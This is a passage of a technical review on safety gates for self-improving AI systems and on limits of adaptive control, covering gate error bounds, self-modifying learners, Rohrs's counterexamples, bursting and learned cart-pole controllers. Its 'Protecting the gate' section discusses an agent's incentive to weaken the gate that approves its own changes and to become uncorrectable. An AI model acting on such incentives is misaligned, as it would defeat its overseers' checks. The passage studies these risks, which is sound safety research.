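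With a million proposals, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1, the gate may accept at most one in a million unsafe changes, so its threshold must be 4.75. About 87 in a million safe changes measure above that threshold, so the gate accepts at most about 87 safe changes on average, and only if all the proposals are safe. The total risk of 1 is the expected number of errors if all the proposals are unsafe. If half are safe, the gate accepts on average about 44 safe changes and 0.5 unsafe changes.

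There is a trade-off between total risk and the number of accepted changes. Raising the allowed total risk from 1 to 100 raises the ceiling on accepted changes from 87 to about 3,300. Longer runs raise it very little, because each proposal then gets a smaller share of the risk. Reaching 1,000 accepted changes at a total risk of 1 would take about five trillion proposals.

For a fixed set of measurements, the ceiling applies to every gate, including one that learns, and in that sense it fits the definition of a conservation law. But better measurements raise the ceiling, from about 3,000 at a separation of 2 to 500,000 at 4.75. Twenty-three independent measurements, each with a separation of 1, would together reach the higher ceiling. Real tests often miss the same problems, so the number needed could be much higher. The trade-off is hardest to avoid when the evidence itself is limited, as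 on Saligrama's thermal device, where a safe learner could never collect more than one nat.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) also uses a fixed error budget. The base model stays frozen, and the system can modify only a small adapter and the software around the model. The gate is anytime-valid, meaning its error guarantee holds no matter when evidence collection stops, so a doubtful change can be tested for longer before it is accepted or rejected.

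### Why the verifier appears to escape

Scrivens contrasts the classifier's 87 accepted changes with about 500,000 for what the paper calls a verifier. The verifier starts from a controller with parameters $\theta_0$ that an expensive check has already found safe. In the main example, a simulated robot has to steer around obstacles. The check covers a fixed list of journeys and finds the margin $m$, the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle. Let $L$ be the most that the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The verifier accepts new parameters $\theta$ if

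$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| < \frac{m}{L}.$$

Inside this ball, the path moves by less than $m$, so the robot hits nothing on the listed journeys. The verifier therefore never accepts an unsafe change if $m$ and $L$ are correct.

This doesn't contradict the bound on classifiers, because the two gates have different information. The bound assumes that any measurement a safe change can produce may also come from an unsafe one. The ball contains no unsafe changes, so the assumption fails for any gate that can measure the distance to $\theta_0$. The verifier's test is a yes-or-no rule applied to a measurement, and a classifier given the same distance could use the same rule. So the verifier succeeds because somebody has already found a region with no unsafe changes. Floyd, in *Most Verification Is Just Bigger Classification*, a blog post replying to Scrivens, instead distinguishes the two by their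 output, since a verifier returns a trace that others can challenge and a classifier returns only a label. The trace is a practical advantage, but the ball's guarantee comes from the earlier safety check and the bound on $L$.

The figure of 500,000 also assumes changes so small that about half of them land inside the ball. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested both kinds of gate on a robot controller with 240 parameters. The verifier accepted all 500 tiny changes it received. The changes used to test the classifiers were about 30 times larger, and at that size the verifier's chance of accepting one was below one in a million. The classifiers accepted some safe changes, along with many unsafe ones.

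Accepting infinitely many changes doesn't guarantee unlimited improvement either. All the changes a single ball permits lie within $m/L$ of the starting point. In one test, 200 accepted steps inside a ball improved the robot's performance by about 3%. To go further, the system must repeat the computationally demanding check at a new centre and draw a new ball there. Ten successive balls improved performance by about 10%, but in the run Scrivens tabulates, the margin fell from 0.36 to 0.05.

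When a simulated arm had to avoid obstacles in a harder version of the test, the margin shrank almost to nothing. The verifier used an estimate of $L$, and in one of five runs it accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. Without obstacles the margin grew, but "safe" in that test meant earning a reward above a threshold, so any improvement in reward widened the margin.

The classifiers in these tests judged controllers from their parameters, or from summaries such as the sizes of the weight matrices, without running them. Scrivens also let three other gates run the full safety simulation on every change, and two of them accepted no unsafe changes while still accepting some safe ones. A full simulation took 410 milliseconds, compared with 0.01 milliseconds for the ball test. Part of the apparent trade-off between safety and improvement therefore comes from limiting the time spent checking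 each change.

### What "safe" means for a language model

The robot's guarantee depends on a distance that a simulator can measure, and language models have no obvious equivalent. Scrivens tested the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using a small add-on that limited changes to 147,456 parameters. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball passed, as did 92 of 100 outside it.

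This test gives little evidence about safety in any ordinary sense, since a model can predict text well and still help someone build a weapon. It is also weak evidence for the ball. Fifty passes out of fifty are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, and random changes are unlikely to fall along the few directions in which a model deteriorates quickly. Scrivens capped the ball's radius at 2.53, half the size of the add-on's parameter vector, instead of using the formula $m/L$, which gives about 97 with the reported numbers. Inside that ball the perplexity rose by at most 0.05, which is well below the limit.

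A second test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, and defined safety by its answers to adversarial prompts. With ten prompts, the ball test approved 79% of 200 training steps without a full check, and the model passed all 42 full checks. With 50 prompts, the ball test approved about 76%, but the model failed 20 of the 49 full checks. Its final score on the prompts was 0.98 out of 1, which counted as unsafe. Scrivens presents the results as evidence that the method works with any safety test. They also show that passing with ten prompts was weak evidence that the model would pass with 50, and nobody can list every prompt that matters.

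A gate can be sound for the property it checks while the system loses a property that nobody wrote down, much as the true score falls in Moser and colleagues' chain of updates. Scrivens describes calculating a valid $L$ for large language models as an open problem, but even a perfect value would certify safety only under the chosen definition.

### When a learner changes what it can learn

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) instead ask whether a system that modifies itself can still learn reliably from data. An earlier version was titled *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*.

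Wang and colleagues measure a learner's flexibility by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples it could fit under every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels. A learner with a VC dimension of 100 can fit some set of 100 examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit on those examples is no evidence that it has learned anything. They consider the set of all predictors that the system could reach by changing itself, and prove that this set is learnable, with a guarantee that holds for every distribution of data, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

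One example is a learner that separates two classes with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree. Each increase lets it fit the existing data at least as well as before, so a system that rewards fit can approve one increase after another. Without a cap on the degree, no amount of data is enough for the guarantee. With a cap, the learner can still change its optimiser and its settings as often as it likes. This is a threshold result because any finite cap preserves learnability, though a higher cap requires more data.

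They also propose a gate with two conditions. The system must stay within a fixed collection whose VC dimension is at most $K$, and each change must reduce the error on held-out data by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$, where $\varepsilon$ allows for sampling error and $\tau$ is the guaranteed real improvement. The gate is sound with high probability, but it is incomplete because it rejects some real improvements. Ignoring constants, $K = 100$ and a million held-out examples make $\varepsilon$ about 0.01, so the gate rejects any change that improves measured accuracy by less than two percentage points.

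The number of accepted changes is also finite. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest achievable error is 10% and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes. This system fails Scrivens's second requirement because it eventually stops accepting changes, but it may stop because little remains to improve. Requiring infinitely many accepted changes is therefore a poor test of adaptivity when the possible improvement is limited.

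*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, builds on this theorem to argue that self-modification can make an agent impossible to correct, because corrections from people are also data it has to learn from. The theorem shows something weaker, that a guarantee covering every possible distribution disappears, and Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often learn well without one. They also assume that the data come from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent that changes itself usually changes the data it encounters.

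### Protecting the gate

The two-condition gate works only if the system cannot weaken it. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may gain by relaxing the conditions, so the gate needs a safeguard, and that safeguard needs its own, and so on. They suggest that every change to the gate should come with a proof that the cap still holds, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

One solution is a gate that the improving system cannot edit, as described in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026). The gate's decision rule has only 72 possible inputs, so a computer could check all of them against five requirements. One is that the gate must rely on externally verified correctness and ignore the model's own confidence. Under this gate, a small model's accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20% to 70%. The exhaustive check covers only the gate's logic, so the evidence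 that the model improved still comes from a sample of tasks.

Some training methods have no independent gate. In self-rewarding training, for example, a language model scores its own answers and learns from the scores. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what a single update can achieve, and this limit depends critically on the quality of the initial model.

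An agent's incentive to attack the gate that approves its changes depends on how the agent values the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent built to maximise its immediate reward at each step has an incentive to modify itself, but an agent that foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function does not. The proof assumes that the agent knows those effects in advance, and the result is of little use if the original utility function was bad.

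## Adaptive controllers that failed in analysis and simulation

An adaptive controller usually has no gate. It updates its parameters continually and each change takes effect at once, so a safety proof has to cover the update rule itself. By 1980, researchers had proved that several such rules keep the loop stable, but simulations soon produced instabilities that the proofs seemed to exclude. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews these failures and some older ones. Engineers already distrusted adaptive control after the 1967 crash of an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive controller (*The X-15 3-65 Accident*), and Anderson considers their distrust warranted.

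### The MIT rule and the speed of adaptation

The MIT rule, $d\theta/dt = -k\,e\,\nabla_\theta e$, sometimes worked and sometimes made the loop unstable, and for years nobody could predict which would happen.

The car with the half-second engine lag shows the cause. Its response from throttle to speed is $1/(s^2+3s+2)$, which has the general form $1/(s^2+as+b)$. (Here $a$ and $b$ are just the coefficients of this expression.) Suppose the controller multiplies a constant command $R$ by an adjustable gain $\theta$, whose correct value is $\theta^*$. The gap $e$ between actual and desired speed then obeys

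$$\ddot e + a\,\dot e + b\,e = (\theta - \theta^*)R.$$

Once the car has settled, changing $\theta$ by one unit changes $e$ by $R/b$. The MIT rule therefore becomes $d\theta/dt = -\gamma R e$, with $\gamma = k/b$. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\dddot e + a\,\ddot e + b\,\dot e + \gamma R^2 e = 0.$$

The Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on such equations, shows that the error dies out only if $\gamma R^2 < ab$. For this car $ab$ is 6. With the same car, the same program and $\gamma = 1$, a command of 2 gives $\gamma R^2 = 4$ and the speed settles, while a command of 3 gives 9 and the speed oscillates more and more widely.

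At about 1.4 rad/s, the car's response lags a quarter of a cycle behind the throttle. The update rule accumulates errors over time, which adds another quarter cycle of lag. Corrections at that frequency therefore arrive half a cycle late and act in the wrong direction, and a larger command makes them stronger.

The rule calculates its gradient as if $\theta$ were constant while the car responds. This is nearly true when adaptation is slow, and the error in $\theta$ then shrinks at a rate of about $\gamma R^2/b$. The loop becomes unstable when this rate reaches $a = 3$ per second, the sum of the car's two decay rates, 1 and 2. Making adaptation much slower than the car's response prevents this instability.

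This reduces adaptivity. To stay at half the limit for commands up to 10, the designer must set $\gamma = 0.03$. With a command of 1, the controller then needs about 67 seconds to remove most of the error in $\theta$. Dividing the update by the squared command would even out the speed of adaptation across commands, but adaptation would still have to be slower than the car's response.

Later designs have the same problem. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* shows that the delay a standard adaptive control loop can tolerate tends to zero as the adaptation gain grows. In one of the paper's simulations, a delay of two milliseconds made the loop unstable.

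### Bursting

Some adaptive loops run smoothly for a long time, oscillate violently for a moment, and then settle again. Engineers call this bursting. One cause is that data collected under good control contain little information about the plant, as in Simchowitz and Foster's problem.

Consider a cruise control that acts once per second on the plant

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - d\,y_t + b\,u_t,$$

where $d$ is the fraction of speed lost to drag in each step and $b$ is the speed gained per unit of throttle. At a constant speed the two effects balance, so $d\,y = b\,u$, and the data reveal only the ratio of $d$ to $b$. The estimates $\hat d = c\,d$ and $\hat b = c\,b$ fit equally well for any positive $c$.

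Suppose the controller chooses the throttle that should reach the set speed $r$ in one step, so $u_t = (r - y_t + \hat d\,y_t)/\hat b$. Substituting this into the plant gives

$$y_{t+1} - r = \left(1 - \frac1c\right)(y_t - r).$$

The car holds the right speed whatever $c$ is, so a wrong value causes no visible error. Sensor noise pushes $c$ up and down, and nothing in the data corrects it. When $c$ falls below one half, the factor in brackets drops below $-1$ and the loop becomes unstable. At $c = 0.4$, each error is one and a half times as large as the last and has the opposite sign, so an error of 0.01 km/h exceeds 1 km/h after 12 steps.

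The oscillation makes speed and throttle vary enough for the identifier to estimate $d$ and $b$ separately. This brings $c$ back to about 1, and the car settles. Once the speed is constant again, $c$ starts to drift, which leads to another burst.

The condition that prevents this drift is persistent excitation. To state it exactly, let $w$ be the vector of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here $(-y, u)$. In continuous time, the condition requires positive numbers $T$ and $\delta$ such that

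$$\int_t^{t+T} w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau \ \ge\ \delta I \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In other words, any change in the parameters must have a noticeable effect on the predictions within every window of length $T$. At constant speed, moving the estimates along the direction $(d, b)$ changes the prediction by $-d\,y + b\,u = 0$, so the condition fails. The car's initial acceleration doesn't help for long, because the condition applies to every window.

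Neural networks that learn during flight can drift in the same way. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), their weights may drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays bounded.

An engineer can restore excitation by adding a small test signal to the throttle, but this makes the speed less steady. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) describes a test signal that fades to zero while the estimates still converge. The signal must fade no faster than the estimates improve, so the controller learns more slowly than it would with a constant signal.

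Bursts can also occur when there is enough excitation. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives an example with a single unknown parameter, which a constant input is enough to identify. The plant is $y_{t+1} = \theta_0 y_t + a + u_t$, but the designer's model omits the constant $a$. At equilibrium, the output still matches its target $y_0$ exactly, but the parameter estimate is wrong by $a/y_0$. With Åström's settings and $a = 0.9$, this equilibrium is stable for a target of 1 but becomes unstable if the target falls below about 0.94, and the loop then bursts repeatedly.

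Noise can cause bursts too, because adaptation feeds sensor noise into the controller's parameters. Åström analyses a simple linear system whose coefficient fluctuates randomly. On average its state returns to zero, but large excursions are far more common than under a normal distribution, and if the coefficient fluctuates strongly enough, the state's variance is infinite.

### Rohrs's counterexamples

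The stability proofs of the late 1970s assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, the number of its poles minus the number of its zeros. Knowing this, the designer could limit the lag in the part of the loop that carries the error to at most 90 degrees at every frequency, a property called positive realness. Real plants lag further at high frequencies, where parts bend and actuators respond late. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) examined how the published algorithms behave on such plants.

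Their test plant is

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The designer knows only the first factor. The second describes well-damped dynamics about fifteen times faster, which a designer might reasonably ignore. The controller applies $u = k_y y + k_r r$ and adjusts both gains to make the plant behave like the model $3/(s+3)$. The gains start at $k_y = -0.65$ and $k_r = 1.14$. If they stay constant, the loop is stable at these values and remains so until $k_y$ reaches about $-17$, where it starts to oscillate at 16.1 rad/s.

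The runs below come from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), who corrected errors in their earlier simulations, and from the journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985).

| Command $r$ | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | no instability seen |
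| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | settles for a long time, then unstable |

The update rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the result over time. When both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product has a constant part, so the gains grow steadily for as long as the wave lasts. In the first run, the plant's lag at 16.1 rad/s also makes the correction reinforce the error, and the loop becomes unstable while its gains are still well within the range that is safe for constant gains.

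The last run is the most troubling, because the command is zero and the controller only has to hold the output steady. Let $\kappa = -k_y$ and let $D$ be the disturbance. If the gain changes slowly, the measured error is $D/(1+2\kappa)$ and $\kappa$ increases at a rate equal to the square of that error, so $(1+2\kappa)^3$ grows by $6D^2$ per second. With $D = 3$, the gain reaches the limit of 17 after about 800 seconds. Until then the measured error shrinks from 1.3 to less than 0.1, so an engineer watching it would think the controller was improving.

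A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. By the same calculation, the failure would take about 22 hours with $D = 0.3$. Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output.

In 1982 they concluded that none of the algorithms they had considered could be used with confidence in practice, because instability would set in "with a high probability". By 1985 they accepted adaptive control where engineers could guarantee stability in some other way, for instance by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

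Anderson writes that the counterexample "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms" but did not rule out every one. In *A Commentary on the C.E. Rohrs et al. Paper* (1985), which the journal printed directly after the article, Karl Johan Åström advises "don't fit a model to bad data". He explains that a constant command identifies only one parameter, so a controller that adjusts two can drift along a curve of equally good values until the loop becomes unstable. A sine wave identifies both parameters, and it prevents this drift if its frequency is low enough and it is strong enough to outweigh high-frequency noise.

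This explains why a slow sine wave in the command kept the loop stable in the second run in the table. But Rohrs and colleagues point out that excitation at the wrong frequency caused the first failure, and that even with good excitation the loop may tolerate only very small modelling errors.

Even given Åström's explanation, the failure is unusual for a feedback system. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe the slow drift as "a new phenomenon not observed in feedback systems with fixed parameters". On Rohrs's plant, a controller that kept its starting gains would have stayed stable in every run in the table.

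### What the remedies cost

Most remedies limit when or how far the parameters can move. A dead zone stops the updates whenever the error is smaller than a threshold. In the last of Rohrs's runs, a threshold of 0.5 would stop the gain at 2.5, far below the limit of 17, but the controller would then never correct the remaining error. The designer also needs to know roughly how large the disturbance can be, since a threshold below 0.086 would let the gain pass 17 before the updates stopped.

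Leakage adds a term $-\sigma\theta$ to the update, which pulls the parameter towards zero. With $\sigma = 0.002$, the gain in the same run would level off at about 10. Leakage also erases what the controller has learned correctly. Once the disturbance stopped, the gain would lose most of its value in a little over eight minutes. If the plant needs that gain for stability, leakage can cause bursts.

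*Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* (2026) keeps the update rule unchanged but freezes the parameters once vibration has stayed low for long enough. From then on, the controller has constant gains.

Nguyen's own remedy shows the price in numbers. It adds a damping term of strength $\nu$ to the update. When Nguyen applies it to Rohrs's plant and lets adaptation become very fast, the control law tends to

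$$u = \frac{2}{\nu}\,(y_m - y),$$

where $y_m$ is the desired output. The output then settles at $4/(4+\nu)$ of a constant command.

| Damping $\nu$ | Phase margin | Shortfall from a constant command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.117 | 0° | 3% |
| 0.426 | 45° | 10% |
| 1 | 78° | 20% |

Accuracy therefore falls smoothly as robustness increases. But the formula for $u$ contains no adaptive parameter. In this limiting case the controller is proportional, with constant gain $2/\nu$, and $\nu = 0.117$ gives a gain of 17, the limit found above. So the trade-off in the table comes from ordinary feedback on this plant, not from adaptation.

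*Uncertainty in Sampled Systems* (1985) reports that filtering a plant's signals and sampling them slowly may also reduce high-frequency uncertainty enough to restore positive realness. The controller then cannot react to changes faster than the sampling rate.

*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) studies one such restriction, projection, which keeps the parameters inside a range chosen in advance. It proves that with projection all signals stay bounded, from any starting point and for any command, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes those in Rohrs's plant. The result does not require excitation, but the designer has to know a suitable range.

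*Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves a stronger kind of bound for sampled plants. The effect of the starting state decays exponentially, and past commands and disturbances affect the signals at most in proportion to their size:

$$\|\phi(k)\| \le c_1\lambda^{k-t_0}\|\phi(t_0)\| + \sum_{j=t_0}^{k-1} c_1\lambda^{k-1-j}\bigl(|r(j)| + |d(j)| + |d_\Delta(j)|\bigr).$$

Here $\phi$ collects recent inputs and outputs, $r$ is the command, $d$ is the disturbance and $d_\Delta$ is the effect of unmodelled dynamics. If $d_\Delta$ never exceeds a fraction $\mu$ of $\|\phi\|$, the loop is stable whenever $c_1\mu/(1-\lambda) < 1$. With $c_1 = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, this guarantees stability for unmodelled effects below 1% of $\|\phi\|$. The guarantee is uniform and applies to a controller that keeps adapting, though such a small tolerance may be of little practical use.

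More flexible models may reduce the amount of unmodelled behaviour a controller can tolerate. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability when unmodelled effects stay below a threshold $\delta_0$, and also considers neural network models. A larger network can fit the plant better and so leave less unmodelled, but it can also react more sharply to small changes in its input, which lowers $\delta_0$. Nobody has yet worked out whether the better fit makes up for the lower threshold.

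### Redesign and switching

Anderson also discusses how a model identified while one controller is running may be valid only for similar controllers, a problem that better data alone do not solve. Under a gentle controller, Rohrs's plant behaves almost exactly like $2/(s+1)$, and a designer who trusts this model will conclude that any amount of negative feedback is safe. A redesign with a gain of 20 would be unstable on the real plant, even though the model fitted all the data.

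The cautious approach is iterative redesign, in which the engineer changes the controller a little, collects new data, and identifies the plant again before making the next change. As the gain rises, the fast dynamics show up in the data before they become dangerous. Because each set of data supports only a small change, reaching a good design may take many rounds, and there may not be enough time if the plant changes abruptly.

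Multiple-model adaptive control switches between prepared controllers instead of continuously adjusting one. Engineers prepare several models of the plant and a controller for each. A supervisor compares the models' predictions with recent data and selects the controller for the model that fits best. As with gain scheduling, engineers can test every controller before use.

But designers cannot test every controller on the real plant, and the supervisor may connect an unsuitable one before the data show the mistake. Proofs for such schemes typically assume that at least one controller on the list suits the plant, and show that the supervisor eventually settles on one that works. They don't rule out large errors before then. A longer list covers more plants but gives the supervisor more wrong choices to eliminate.

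### Tsakalis's lower bound

Most of the failures above happened because a theorem's assumptions didn't hold. The plant had more lag than the proof allowed, the disturbance wasn't zero, or the input carried too little information. Better rules and more prior knowledge then restored a guarantee, so no general conservation law rules one out.

The result closest to such a law is in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997). It covers every estimator whose estimates stay inside a known set $M$ of possible parameters and converge to the correct values whenever the input is persistently exciting and some constant parameters fit the data exactly. These two properties sound like minimum requirements for a good learner.

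Tsakalis proves that bounded disturbances make bursts unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose the output is $y = \theta w + d$, where the true $\theta$ is 1, the estimator allows values from 1 to 3, and the disturbance $d$ never exceeds 0.01. If the input $w$ is 0.005 and the disturbance is 0.01, the output is 0.015. An undisturbed plant with $\theta = 3$ would produce the same output, so the estimate converges to 3. If the input then jumps to 10, the estimator predicts 30 but the plant delivers about 10, and this sudden large error is a burst.

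Reducing the disturbance doesn't help. With a limit of 0.0001, an input of 0.00005 misleads the estimator in the same way, and the later error is still about 20. In general, the worst recurring error is

$$\|w\|_\infty \max_{\theta\in M}|\theta - \theta^*| + \delta,$$

where $\|w\|_\infty$ is the largest input, $\theta^*$ the true parameter and $\delta$ the limit on the disturbance. The average error can stay low, because the bursts are short.

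A dead zone avoids this bound by stopping adaptation when the error is as small as the disturbance. The estimator then no longer converges on every exciting input, so it lacks the second property. In Tsakalis's simulations, a dead zone greatly reduced the bursts but increased the tracking error between them. Another method used the data to shrink $M$ during operation and kept both the bursts and the error between them small. It requires a bound on the disturbance at every moment, including the start-up period.

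Neither method solves the problem if the plant changes. If a car stands unused all winter while its brakes slowly rust, the controller receives no data about the brakes, and its old estimate is wrong when the driver next needs them. Tsakalis proves a similar lower bound for parameters that change arbitrarily slowly. The bound also holds for estimators with dead zones that are small compared with $M$.

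These bounds concern prediction errors. Tsakalis doesn't prove them for complete control loops, but in a simulated loop the parameters drifted to values that made the loop unstable, causing large bursts.

In the example, a fixed estimate of $\theta = 2$ would never be wrong by more than about 10 at full input, half the adaptive estimator's worst error. But if the true value were 1, the fixed estimate would still be wrong by 10 there however much good data arrived, while the adaptive estimator would soon make almost no error.

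## Experiments on learned control policies

The adaptive controllers in the last section changed their parameters while they operated. Engineers who use neural networks more often train a policy and freeze it before use. Control theory's bounds can apply to these policies too, but the bounds only limit what any controller can achieve. Experiments are needed to measure how close trained policies come to them and how much data training requires.

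### A stick that the camera sees only in part

In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained controllers to balance a simulated stick hinged to a cart, a standard test called the cart-pole. The cart weighs 1 kg, and the stick weighs 0.1 kg and is 1 m long. Fifty times a second, the controller chooses a force to push the cart along its track. Each run starts with the stick within about 3 degrees of vertical. It ends after ten seconds, or earlier if the stick tilts more than 15 degrees or the cart moves more than 60 cm from the centre.

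The controller has to rely on a camera, and Xu and colleagues hid part of the stick from it, starting at the top. The controller receives only the position of the highest visible point, at height $\ell_0$. Two numbers then determine how hard the task is:

$$p = 1+\tau\sqrt{\frac{(M+m)g}{M\ell}}, \qquad q = 1+\tau\sqrt{\frac{g}{\ell-\ell_0}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time step of 0.02 seconds, $g$ is gravity, $\ell$ is the stick's length, and $M$ and $m$ are the masses of cart and stick.

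The unstable pole $p$ is the factor by which an uncorrected tilt grows at each step, here about 1.066. The unstable zero $q$ is the corresponding growth factor for a motion that the camera cannot see. If the cart moves so that the visible point stays still, the stick pivots about that point, and the hidden part above it topples like a stick of length $\ell-\ell_0$. Shorter sticks topple faster, so with only the top 10 cm hidden, $q$ is about 1.20 and the unseen motion grows much faster than an ordinary fall. Hiding more of the stick lengthens the part that topples, which brings $q$ down towards $p$ and makes an ordinary fall look more like the unseen motion.

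Xu and colleagues use this to bound $T = 1 - S$, where $S$ is the sensitivity function. $T$ is the factor by which the loop passes sensor noise on to the position of the visible point. For every linear controller that stabilises the stick,

$$\max_\omega |T| \ \ge\ \left|\frac{pq-1}{p-q}\right|.$$

The proof treats $T$ as a function of a complex number $\zeta$, whose values on the unit circle correspond to the frequencies. The plant's response is infinite at $\zeta = p$, so $T(p) = 1$, and zero at $\zeta = q$, so $T(q) = 0$. Dividing $T$ by $(\zeta-q)/(1-q\zeta)$ leaves the peak unchanged, because this factor has magnitude 1 at every frequency. The quotient has no singularities outside the unit circle, so by the maximum modulus theorem its magnitude at $p$ cannot exceed its peak. That magnitude is the right-hand side of the bound.

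With 90 cm of the stick visible, the bound is about 2.1, and with 50 cm it is about 7.0. At a height of 9 cm, $p$ and $q$ coincide and the bound is infinite. The joint centre of mass of the cart and stick is at this height and does not move sideways when the stick falls, so a camera tracking it would not detect the fall.

The proof, like Leong and Doyle's argument about the human brain, covers only linear controllers. But Xu and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Khargonekar and Poolla with analogous bounds for nonlinear, time-varying controllers of linear plants. The stick is almost a linear plant when it is near vertical.

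### How well the trained controllers balanced it

Xu and colleagues tested controllers learned by two methods. In reinforcement learning, a neural network tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward, here one point for each step survived. The network could use the last 200 position readings. The second method, identified control, pushes the cart at random, fits a linear model to the results, and computes a controller designed to tolerate errors in that model.

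Each controller received either exact positions or position estimates that a second network made from depth images or ordinary colour images. The estimates were typically off by 0.03% of the range for depth images and 0.25% for colour. The table gives the average number of steps survived, out of 500, for exact positions, depth images and colour images in that order. The bounds come from the formula above.

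| Visible height | Bound on noise amplification | Reinforcement learning | Identified control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | no unstable zero | 500 / 500 / 420 | 380 / 396 / 361 |
| 90 cm | 2.1 | 500 / 500 / 252 | 296 / 241 / 229 |
| 80 cm | 2.9 | 500 / 471 / 125 | 127 / 90 / 24 |
| 70 cm | 3.9 | 89 / 93 / 81 | 14 / 4 / 6 |

Performance falls as more of the stick is hidden, and down to 80 cm it falls much more steeply when the images are noisier. A bound on noise amplification predicts this combined effect. Hiding the top 20 cm did not affect reinforcement learning with exact positions, but with colour images it reduced survival from 420 steps to 125.

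Identified control did worse almost everywhere because its linear controllers balanced the stick only from small starting angles. At 90 cm with depth images, half of the runs ended within three steps, while 41% lasted the full ten seconds. At 70 cm, the average run was shorter than the roughly 25 steps the stick would take to fall without control, so the controller was knocking it over.

However, identified control reached its best performance with fewer than 20,000 data points, while reinforcement learning needed more than 500,000. The reinforcement learner also took longer to train as the visible height fell.

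### What simulations of simple plants can show

With a plant this simple, researchers can calculate the limit exactly and change one difficulty at a time. But Xu and colleagues measured survival rather than noise amplification, so their results don't show how close any policy came to the limit.

Amplified sensor noise cannot explain why reinforcement learning with exact positions succeeded in every test at 80 cm and failed in every test at 70 cm. For the linear model without noise, some controller balances the stick at either height. That controller may need larger movements than the 60 cm limit allows, or training may have failed to find it. The failure of one learning method doesn't prove that a task is impossible. In the 80 cm row, for example, identified control mostly failed but reinforcement learning did not.

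*React to Surprises* (2025) varied the mass of the stick in a linear cart-pole model. A policy built on a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, worked over most of the range but became unstable when the stick was light. Recurrent policies also became unstable in runs longer than those used in training. An architecture that can only represent policies that keep the control loop stable came close to the best possible performance at every mass. Restricting the policy to a provably stable class therefore reduced performance very little in this model.

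Success in simulation is weaker evidence, because a simple model leaves out the hardware. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026), researchers trained a policy in simulation to swing up a stick. On the real hardware, the policy switched the motor between its extremes so violently that the cart slipped and its plastic wheels broke. Adding moderate noise to the simulation reproduced the switching. The researchers then trained the policy with a low-pass filter that smoothed out rapid changes in its actions.

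### How a control limit becomes a learning cost

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use policy gradients. They estimate how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would affect the average cost, then move the parameters in the direction that lowers the cost. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues prove in *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (2022) that this estimate becomes very noisy when a linear plant is hard to control or observe.

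Their proof uses two different plants that behave identically under the same control rule, as in Simchowitz and Foster's problem. If the rule is optimal for the first plant, its gradient is zero there but not on the second. A learner whose data cannot distinguish the two plants must therefore get the gradient wrong on at least one of them.

Suppose the control strengths of the two plants differ by $\Delta$. The gradients then differ by

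$$2\,|\Delta\,P\,(a+bk)\,\Gamma|,$$

where $P$ measures the long-run cost of a deviation, $a+bk$ is the factor by which the controlled plant multiplies a deviation at each step, and $\Gamma$ is the variance of the state under the rule. With $N$ runs of $T$ steps, the data cannot reveal a $\Delta$ much smaller than $1/\sqrt{NT}$. The error in the gradient therefore depends on $P$ and $\Gamma$, which can both be enormous. If the plant is unstable and the control strength $b$ tends to zero, the error grows without limit. Ziemann and colleagues also simulated a plant with $a = 1$, and the estimates became noisier as $b$ fell, both when they fitted a model first and when they estimated the gradient directly from trial runs.

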